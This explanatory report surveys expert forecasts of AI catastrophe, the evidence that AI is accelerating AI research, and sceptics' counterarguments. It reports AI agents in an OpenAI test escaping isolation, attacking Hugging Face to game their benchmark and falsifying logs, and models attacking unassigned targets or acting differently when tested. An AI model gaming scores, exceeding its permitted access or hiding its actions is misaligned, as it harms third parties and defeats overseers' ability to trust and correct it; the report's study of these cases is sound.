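# Expert predictions of AI catastrophe, and how competition and investment respond to them

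## What the predictions are about, and who builds and funds advanced AI

Predictions of AI catastrophe are estimates of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause harm on a very large scale, whether a single deadly failure or human extinction. AI researchers, forecasters and the heads of AI companies make them, usually as percentages. Alan Turing already expected in 1951 that thinking machines would at some stage take control, but the percentages came into wide use only in 2023, after the American company OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model well ahead of its predecessors, and scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton began to warn the public. They made headlines again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

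Two recent forecasts of harm from AI, one of 62% and one of 10%, concern very different events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a panel polled in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. A fault in an automated signalling system that killed 50 rail passengers would count. The 10% figure is the median chance that people who publish AI research gave to AI causing human extinction or comparably final disempowerment, with no deadline. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents their survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and released in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the median.

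One person could give both answers without contradiction. To compare two such figures, a reader needs to know how much harm counts (the threshold), by when (the horizon), what the forecaster assumes about the world in the meantime (the condition), and who answered. Headlines usually include the percentage but omit some of these details.

### Four thresholds

The lowest threshold for catastrophe in common use is fifty deaths or $100 billion in damage. One bad accident could kill fifty people, while $100 billion is nearly five times the losses that cybercrime victims reported to the FBI in 2025. Since either one is enough, the death threshold probably accounts for much of the 62%.

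*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) defines a catastrophe as more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Its death threshold is 20,000 times the forecasting panel's, but its financial threshold is the same, so a cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would meet both studies' definitions. Saeri and colleagues also counted intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. They acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equivalent, and that a permanent authoritarian order might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

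The Forecasting Research Institute uses a much stricter definition of a global catastrophe, which requires deaths within five years to exceed a tenth of the population at the start of that period. Today that means over 800 million people. The 1918 influenza would not have qualified, since it killed 50 to 100 million out of a world population of roughly 1.8 billion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists the same pandemic as a catastrophe. Its threshold is also about a tenth of humanity, but it counts people affected rather than deaths, and it limits the term to disasters from which recovery remains possible.

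Experts call a catastrophe existential if humanity could not recover from it. The usual wording comes from the AI Impacts survey, which Kauk (2026) quotes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*: "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment here means that people go on living but permanently lose their power over the future. That could happen without any extra deaths, so the threshold isn't simply a higher death toll, and we can't tell from a researcher's answer of 10% how much of that probability is for extinction.

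Extinction taken alone is a demanding claim. *Homo sapiens* lives scattered across the planet, and some populations depend far less than others on modern infrastructure. A process that wrecked the world's institutions would still need some further mechanism to reach every survivor, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues. The collapse of civilisation therefore does not imply extinction. (Nor does extinction have to pass through collapse first.)

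### Horizon, condition and who answered

Among people who worry about AI catastrophe, "near-term" has come to mean either by about 2030 or within ten years, and the two are easy to confuse. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) has "this decade" instead. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes him correctly but changes the date to 2030 a few lines later. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would come to only about 4% by the end of 2030, but Hubinger didn't say how the risk is distributed over the decade.

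Some predicted timelines have since become much shorter. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, spoke in September 2026 of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. By November he had given a specific timeframe. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the government's overthrow. This is an outlier even among people who share his fears, most of whom think in terms of years.

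The assumptions behind a forecast can change its probability as much as its dates do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity is by 2100. The median expert said 2% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Turning either figure into a forecast of what will happen requires an estimate of how likely its assumption is. Other forecasts depend on how people respond to the risk. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a 70% chance of human extinction within three years, but only if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. An unconditional forecast already includes a guess about whether such measures will be taken, so a forecaster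 who says 2% may think the technology is safe, or may think it is dangerous and expect governments to step in.

Answers also varied by group, with the public giving 35%, the experts 62%, and superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, 70%. A median shows little about how much respondents agree. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that in the AI Impacts survey at least a quarter of respondents answered 1% or lower and at least a quarter answered 25% or higher. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got 10%, the figure in his title. That result should not be counted as a second opinion because, as he warns, the models' answers probably echo the expert polls in their training data.

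The table sets out five figures. Four of them are some version of "10%".

| Probability | Threshold | Horizon | Condition | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 50 deaths or $100 billion | End of 2050 | None | Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute |
| At least 10%, for each of 18 kinds of risk out of 24 | 1 million deaths, $100 billion, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | Late 2025 to late 2030 | No new measures against AI risks | Panel average, Saeri and colleagues |
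| 10% | Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute |
| 10% | Extinction or disempowerment | None | None | Median researcher, AI Impacts |
| More than 10% | Extinction | Ten years from September 2026 | None stated | Evan Hubinger |

The Delphi result is the most distorted when others report it. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports it as a single 10% chance that AI causes catastrophic harm. The panel judged 24 kinds of risk separately, including false information and environmental damage, and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance each. These probabilities can't simply be added up because the categories overlap, but the chance that at least one of the risks comes true must be at least 21.5%, the highest single figure.

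People in the field often skip these details and ask for a "P(doom)". The term, which uses the notation P(x) for the probability of x, began as shorthand on an internet forum. Shendruk defines it as the probability that AI causes human extinction, but many people who quote a P(doom) mean something broader. Christiano's 2023 figure became famous as 50%, but that was his estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an outright AI takeover at about 20%. Hinton has given a figure above 50% as his own impression, and 10% to 20% once he allows for the views of others. Both are honest answers to "what is your P(doom)?", which suggests that the question is too loose. A P(doom) is still useful for showing that a person takes the danger seriously, but to serve as a measurement it needs the details from the table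 columns it leaves out.

### Misuse and loss of control

AI could cause large harm by two broad routes. In misuse, people deliberately use an AI system for harmful ends, for example to design a pathogen or attack a power grid; the system may work exactly as its makers intended. In loss of control, AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can stop or correct them. The usual explanation for how this could start is misalignment, in which training leaves a system with goals that differ from those its developers intended. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) left the closed environment of a security test and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, mainly to work out how the test scored them and how to cheat it. No person wanted this attack, but such an incident becomes the outcome Hubinger fears only if people can no longer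 halt the systems afterwards. The two routes overlap in practice, since the skills that make a system useful to a terrorist also make it harder to contain. Grey and Segerie add slower social harms, such as the concentration of power, that can occur without misuse or loss of control.

### Developers, suppliers, investors and governments

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind matter most here because so many of the warnings come from their current and former staff. A safety index from the summer of 2025, which Grey and Segerie reproduce, graded these three along with Elon Musk's xAI, Meta, and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek. None of the seven got better than a D for its preparations against existential risk.

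Training these models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and few developers own enough of them. Microsoft, Amazon and Google run the data centres and rent out computing power. Microsoft has also bought a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have bought stakes in Anthropic, so each owns part of one of its customers. Google also owns a frontier developer that competes with Anthropic. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them.

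Venture capital funds buy shares in young private companies and accept many failures in exchange for a few very large successes. Public investors, including pension funds and ordinary savers, own shares in listed technology and chip companies, so they have a stake in the AI build-out whether or not they chose to. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, and warned in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

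Governments buy AI systems, regulate them and compete with one another over them. The United States and China are the two main centres of development. On June 12, 2026, the US government abruptly used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Routine inspection is weaker. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, has sent researchers into Anthropic, but such access depends on company policy, according to Mother Jones.

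Many of the people who give the high probabilities work in the AI industry, some of them as its leaders. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, and their companies continued to build AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he calls absurdly high, and says he would leave if he did not believe his work reduces the danger. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports his remarks from a series of interviews with twelve current and former employees. In the same series, his colleague Mary Phuong invites viewers to be suspicious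 of her because an AI laboratory pays her salary.

Engineers building advanced AI give odds of about one in ten that it will kill everyone alive, yet their employers hurry to build the next model. An engineer who gave a new aircraft the same odds of killing its passengers would expect the airline to ground it. Perhaps the AI engineers don't quite mean the number, or perhaps they do and think somebody less careful would build the same thing if they stopped. Investors can read the same warnings, and they still fund the work.

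## Why some experts expect catastrophe soon, and why others do not

The case for expecting an AI catastrophe within about ten years has four premises:

1. AI may soon automate much of AI research and so speed up its own progress.
2. Training does not reliably produce systems that stay within what people told them to do.
3. Such systems will have the access and skill to cause mass harm, through misuse or loss of control.
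4. Safeguards and institutions will not be ready in time.

All four premises must hold for a catastrophe to arrive soon by this route, so moderate doubts about each one compound. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets an overall probability of about 41%. At 50% each, it is about 6%. Two people can agree about most of the evidence and still reach very different estimates. The timing depends mainly on the claim about AI research. Someone who rejects that claim may expect the same disaster, but later and with more time to prevent it.

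### AI is taking over part of AI research

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing, wrote in 1965 that a machine far cleverer than any person could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The process he imagined, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, is now called recursive self-improvement. For most of the time since 1965, researchers had no examples of it to measure.

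Developers now publish statistics, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects several of them. At Anthropic, the share of approved code that AI wrote rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with people supervising only in broad terms, and by August it did 26%. Some of the people who supplied the numbers also signed the paper's warning. Its 22 authors include Hinton, his fellow deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

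Lines of code are a poor measure of how much research gets done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, gives success rates instead. In October, agents working alone completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Rates varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement may reflect which jobs researchers choose to hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The researchers who worked on the main training stage of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September model, credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described ideas that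 developed in conversation with the company's coding assistant.

METR researchers spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, trying to measure AI's effect on the pace of progress. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, growth since October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a great deal of uncertainty.

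The "twice as fast" estimate is less certain than it sounds. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other laboratories. METR itself warned that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later years look fast by comparison. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists both caveats.

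Outsiders also have to take much of the finding on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that this happened as Anthropic prepared to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion, and a company in that position gains from appearing to make fast progress. METR takes no payment for its work but accepts free use of the companies' models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the missing details could serve competitors as a road map. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid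 Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also relayed a more reassuring conclusion from METR, that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

### When faster research would sustain itself

For a company's AI progress to become explosive, each improvement has to make the following ones come faster, even without new staff or chips. A company that has doubled the speed of its research may not meet this condition. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when progress would become explosive.

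Their model is a loop. Better algorithms let a developer get a more capable model out of the same computing power, the more capable model does more research, and the research finds better algorithms. For each step they ask how many percent the output rises when the input rises by 1%, a ratio economists call an elasticity. Progress accelerates by itself if

*return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1*

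The return to research accounts for good ideas getting harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set the response of capability to better algorithms at 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch index. The remaining term is how much a more capable model raises research productivity. Nobody has measured it well, so they solve for the minimum value that would make the loop sustain itself, which is 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15. A model that scores one point higher would therefore have to make the developer's research at least 15% more productive. One point is the gap between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

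The actual gain looks smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them about four times as productive. That works out to about 9% per point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. On these numbers, the feedback loop exists but is not yet strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more people and chips.

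The gap between the estimated gain of 9% and the threshold of 15% supports only weak conclusions. The threshold assumes a return to research of 1. Chan and colleagues, who call essentially the same measure *r*, cite historical estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. At 1.9, the threshold drops to about 8%, slightly below the estimated gain. The engineers' reported speed-ups have also risen, and by October users of Anthropic's best internal model put theirs at about twelve times. Over 16 points that would be 15.5% a point, although the newer models presumably score higher, which would spread the gain over more points. METR considered these answers, which came from informal polls on Slack, very weak evidence.

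*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from METR's result. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic assessment and writes for herself. She reasons that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before, because the rest of the progress comes from computing power, which hasn't sped up. Better algorithms depend on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in algorithms, or four to nine times. She puts it at perhaps ten times by now, since the easy ideas are found first. Extended naively, this compounding leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

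Her arithmetic also gives a reason to doubt her conclusion. If ten times the labour produces only twice the progress, something other than labour is already limiting progress. Chan and colleagues list four possible limits: ideas become harder to find, experiments need computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more however clever its designers are. The need for computing power looks the most serious. The limited data suggest that better software alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody outside the companies knows whether they do.

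If these obstacles were overcome and AI did all the research, an *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 would make progress ten times faster in about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's speed would take five weeks. Chan and colleagues present this as a possibility and agree that AI has not reached the threshold, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent models imply, and that much depends on how long each cycle of improvement takes. Growth can still be faster than exponential without going to infinity, and that would be too fast for a regulator to keep up with. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveys experimental systems that keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones,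 but finds no reliable acceleration.

### Training does not reliably keep systems within their instructions

Developers train a model partly by giving it tasks, scoring the results and reinforcing whatever behavior scored well. If the model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended, training can reinforce that too. Researchers had seen this for years in small experiments, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 looked like the same thing on a much larger scale.

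OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its agents could attack software. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another. Between July 7 and 13, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised, makeshift message board and gained access to the internet without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

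Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had been doing and why. Their report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Within four hours, the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole benchmark, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary under the same title. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, and some tried to tamper with the logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were falsified, so even the record of what the agents did should be read with some care.

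The incident is strong evidence that agents from a leading developer can pursue a score far beyond the limits of their task. Hundreds of them cooperated in doing so, and some tried to conceal it. That is alarming even without a theory about what AI secretly wants. But the agents had been assigned to hack, so they applied the skill under test to the wrong target. METR inferred that they were trying to cheat on an exam, which is different from wanting to harm people or hold on to power. Nearly half the agents did not join the attack, and at least one considered it malicious and declined. Nothing suggests that OpenAI lost the ability to switch any of them off.

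The incident's implications for future systems depend on its cause, which remains unknown. The Decoder reports that METR has called for a longer investigation into whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would remove its source. A fault in one training run would be embarrassing but fixable. If the behaviour comes from reward-based training in general, more capable models will also have it and will be better at hiding it. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also published reports that summer on agents that overstepped their limits in cyber tests, which makes one faulty run a less likely explanation.

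The best objection is that all of these cases come from an unusual setting. Testers asked for hacking and rewarded it, and the agents hacked more than the testers wanted. That doesn't tell us how often an agent would do something similar during ordinary work, such as preparing a tax return. Developers can also penalise cheating, but only once they have seen it, and Chan and colleagues, citing OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-6 Astra, say that recent generations have become harder to oversee.

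### From breaking rules to causing mass harm

The more an agent can do, the more dangerous it is if it ignores its limits, and agents can already do a good deal in cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for on targets outside its assignment, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The rate for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%. The increase reflects both skill and willingness to attack, and the percentages alone don't show how much each contributed. Because the filters were off, the result is more relevant to agents used inside the developer, or to an intruder who steals the model, than to an ordinary customer.

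Even a very good hacker would have to take several more steps to kill a million people. An attack would have to disable something people can't live without, such as electricity or clean water, and keep it disabled while engineers work to restore it. Defenders can use AI too, and Chan and colleagues accept that attack and defence in cyberspace might both speed up and keep pace with each other.

They are more worried about biology. AI could help to design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by copying itself, while a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to people one at a time. The best direct test of whether AI helps amateurs with this kind of work is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. Novices in a biology laboratory attempted a series of tasks, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and others with only the internet. The share who completed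 the series was 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it, and the difference was not significant.

This result supports the sceptics. If a chatbot could turn a beginner into a competent virologist, there should have been some sign of it in the trial, but almost everyone failed with or without AI. However, with roughly 75 people in each group, the gap between 5.2% and 6.6% is a difference of one person, and a trial in which so few succeed would easily miss a moderate benefit. The models were also more than a year old by the autumn of 2026. The trial also did not test the case that worries some biosecurity specialists more, in which a trained biologist already has the manual skills and needs help with one difficult step.

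Loss of control would need other abilities. Chan and colleagues describe AI systems that keep running outside their operators' infrastructure and form networks that are hard to shut down, or that corrupt the training of their successors. Nobody has observed either on a dangerous scale. An escaped system would need large numbers of specialised chips, most of which are in data centres whose owners can disconnect them. These limits do not rule out mass harm, but the published evidence for this premise is mainly about computers rather than the harm to people that the conclusion predicts.

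### Whether safeguards will be ready

Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote with the backing of some 30 governments. It found that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a system may behave well during testing and differently afterwards. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most of these remain voluntary. The report also warns that governments may enforce ineffective measures if they act early, or act too late if they wait for proof.

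Anthropic, which publishes more about its risks than most developers, argued in a February 2026 report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR reviewed the argument and did not think the report adequately supported it. Anthropic published a second report in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also thought the public version understated how fast research was accelerating. Anthropic's safety policy sets a further threshold at a doubling of progress that the company can plausibly attribute to AI. The company told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" that threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

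METR could report all this only because Anthropic gave it access. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting rules, including those of California, New York and the European Union, either do not adequately cover AI that a company uses for its own research or do not specify what the company must measure. An intelligence explosion would begin with this internal use, so a government might not learn of one until the company announced it publicly.

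However, people respond to danger, often quite fast. OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. The growth picked up after the Hugging Face incident, which also led the company to pause some training. In their list of reasons why an acceleration might stall, Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of the year. AI can also speed up safety research. A forecaster who extrapolates the growth of capabilities but assumes a fixed response will overestimate the risk of catastrophe.

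Responding after a warning works if there is time between the warning and the disaster. At the current pace, there probably is some. But if AI research compressed a year of progress into five weeks, a law that took two years to pass would come about twenty years' worth of progress too late. Much of the disagreement about safeguards therefore comes from disagreement about how fast AI will advance.

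### The sceptics' own case

Some critics reject the picture of AI behind all four premises. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, has long argued that language models can't lead to human-level intelligence, most recently in September 2026. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate, because a language model writes one fragment of text at a time. If each fragment has a small chance *e* of leading the answer astray, and the errors are independent, an answer of *n* fragments stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of a thousand fragments stays correct only 37% of the time, and a model should have almost no chance of completing much longer tasks.

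Progress since 2023 has counted against this argument. AI systems could then handle research tasks of only a few seconds, and the best now complete some that take experts hours or days. This is probably because the errors are not independent, since an agent that runs its program and sees it fail can correct the mistake. LeCun's other argument has held up better. He thinks that intelligence requires an internal model of how the physical world behaves, which text alone can't supply. That would be a serious obstacle for robots doing physical work such as plumbing, but it matters less for AI research, which takes place almost entirely on computers.

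Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks do well on problems that resemble their training data but fail unpredictably on others, while sounding equally confident in both cases. When GPT-6 Astra came out, he disputed that it was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. Chan and colleagues concede much of the evidence, including that the model fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve, and that current systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work. Unreliable systems would be bad at taking control from people, since a long plan gives them many chances to fail. But they also don't reliably do what they were told, so Marcus's best evidence against rapid progress is also evidence that training leaves systems hard to control.

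The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat inventing a method, building useful products and the slow adoption of those products by organisations as separate steps. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Hospitals and power companies will be even slower to hand important decisions to AI, because their mistakes can do serious harm and they are closely regulated. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. However well a system scores on benchmarks, it has only as much influence as people and institutions give it. Society can also strengthen its defences where attacks would occur, for instance by improving software security or screening DNA orders, without solving alignment first.

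Cunningham and colleagues offer them some support from economics. These economists expect an acceleration to come first in narrow skills whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and later in messier fields. Research could then advance quickly inside the companies with little effect on the wider economy.

Slow adoption protects people less when the first user of an AI system is its developer. An AI company does not need to persuade a hospital board before it lets agents run its experiments, and it has strong commercial reasons to do so quickly. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer was using them. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that the damage was limited, and that breaking into a company is far from governing or destroying a society. Perhaps their deepest disagreement with people who expect catastrophe soon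 is over whether AI can get from one to the other without the cooperation of slow-moving institutions.

### Which premises rest on observation

The claim that training does not reliably keep AI systems within their instructions has the firmest evidence, because investigators have seen agents overstep their limits. AI has also been observed to speed up research at the companies that build it, though outsiders can't verify by how much. The claim that this speed-up will sustain itself is an extrapolation from a few uncertain parameters, which the companies could pin down by publishing how they divide their spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

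The premise about mass harm also combines observation with projection. AI systems have shown skill at cyberattacks, but deaths on a catastrophic scale are a projection from that skill, and the trial with novices found no significant benefit from AI. Weaknesses in current oversight are well documented, but the claim that they will persist until it is too late is a forecast about how quickly AI will advance and how governments and companies will react. Laboratory measurements can settle only part of that forecast.

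## What surveys of AI researchers found

Whether AI research will start to accelerate by itself, and whether governments would react in time, are partly matters of judgment. AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, has surveyed large numbers of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace has led every round of this Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which is the source of many of the claims about what "AI researchers" expect, including the 10% median for extinction or disempowerment.

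### How the survey works

Grace's team recruits people from publication records. For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. (The earlier rounds covered only NeurIPS and ICML.) The team found working email addresses for 18,459 of these people, and 2,778 (15%) replied.

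The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so that worried researchers would have no special reason to take part. In a trial run, offering $50 raised the response rate substantially, so the team offered it to everyone. Most people also got four reminders in just over a week.

Most questions go to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, which keeps the survey short and lets the team test different wordings of a question on comparable groups. This has confused some readers, who may see that only 655 people answered a particular question about extinction and conclude that two thousand others skipped it, when those people saw a different version. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, at least 95% of respondents answered some version of each type of question that mentioned extinction.

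There are two such types. One asks people to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other type comes near the end and asks directly for the probability of extinction or disempowerment. The general wording begins "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing", followed by the outcome. A loss-of-control wording replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and a deadline wording adds "within the next 100 years" to the general one. Each person sees only one of them. The 2023 answers were:

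| Wording | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, no deadline | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Loss of control, no deadline | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| General, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities.

### Results up to 2023

The 2016 survey had 352 respondents and asked only about the five outcomes. The median researcher gave a 5% probability to an extremely bad outcome and 20% to an extremely good one, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The 5% figure predates ChatGPT by six years, though the press has often attributed it to the excitement over ChatGPT.

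Between 2022 and 2023, researchers came to expect high-level machine intelligence much sooner, but they remained about as worried. The combined forecast for when it would have an even chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The mean answer to the general extinction question rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%.

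In 2023, 68% of the AI researchers surveyed thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Someone can hold both views by thinking that AI curing diseases is by far the most likely result, while still seeing a 5% chance of disaster.

Other answers from 2023 suggest less alarm. Of the researchers asked, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks are due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Respondents also rated how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Only taking actions to gain power, which is central to many arguments that AI could cause extinction, had a median rating below an even chance. However, 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals,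 as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face attack.

### The December 2024 round and the jump to 10%

For the fourth round, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. Removing people invited by mistake left 1,580, according to Portfolio. The table compares the four rounds, with the mean and median answers to the general wording of the extinction question.

| Round | Respondents | Mean | Median | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by |
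|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Not asked | Not asked | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 15.7% | 5% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 16.2% | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 18.3% | 10% | 2042 |

The median doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. The doubling overstates how much more worried researchers became, because people asked for a probability tend to choose round numbers such as 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%, and few choose 7%. The median is the middle answer, so it stays at 5% until enough people have raised their estimates, then jumps to 10%.

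In a hypothetical survey of 100 people, 53 answer 5% or less, 47 answer 10% or more, and the median is 5%. If four of those who answered 5% answered 10% instead, 51 people would be at 10% or above and the median would be 10%. The mean would rise by 0.2 percentage points.

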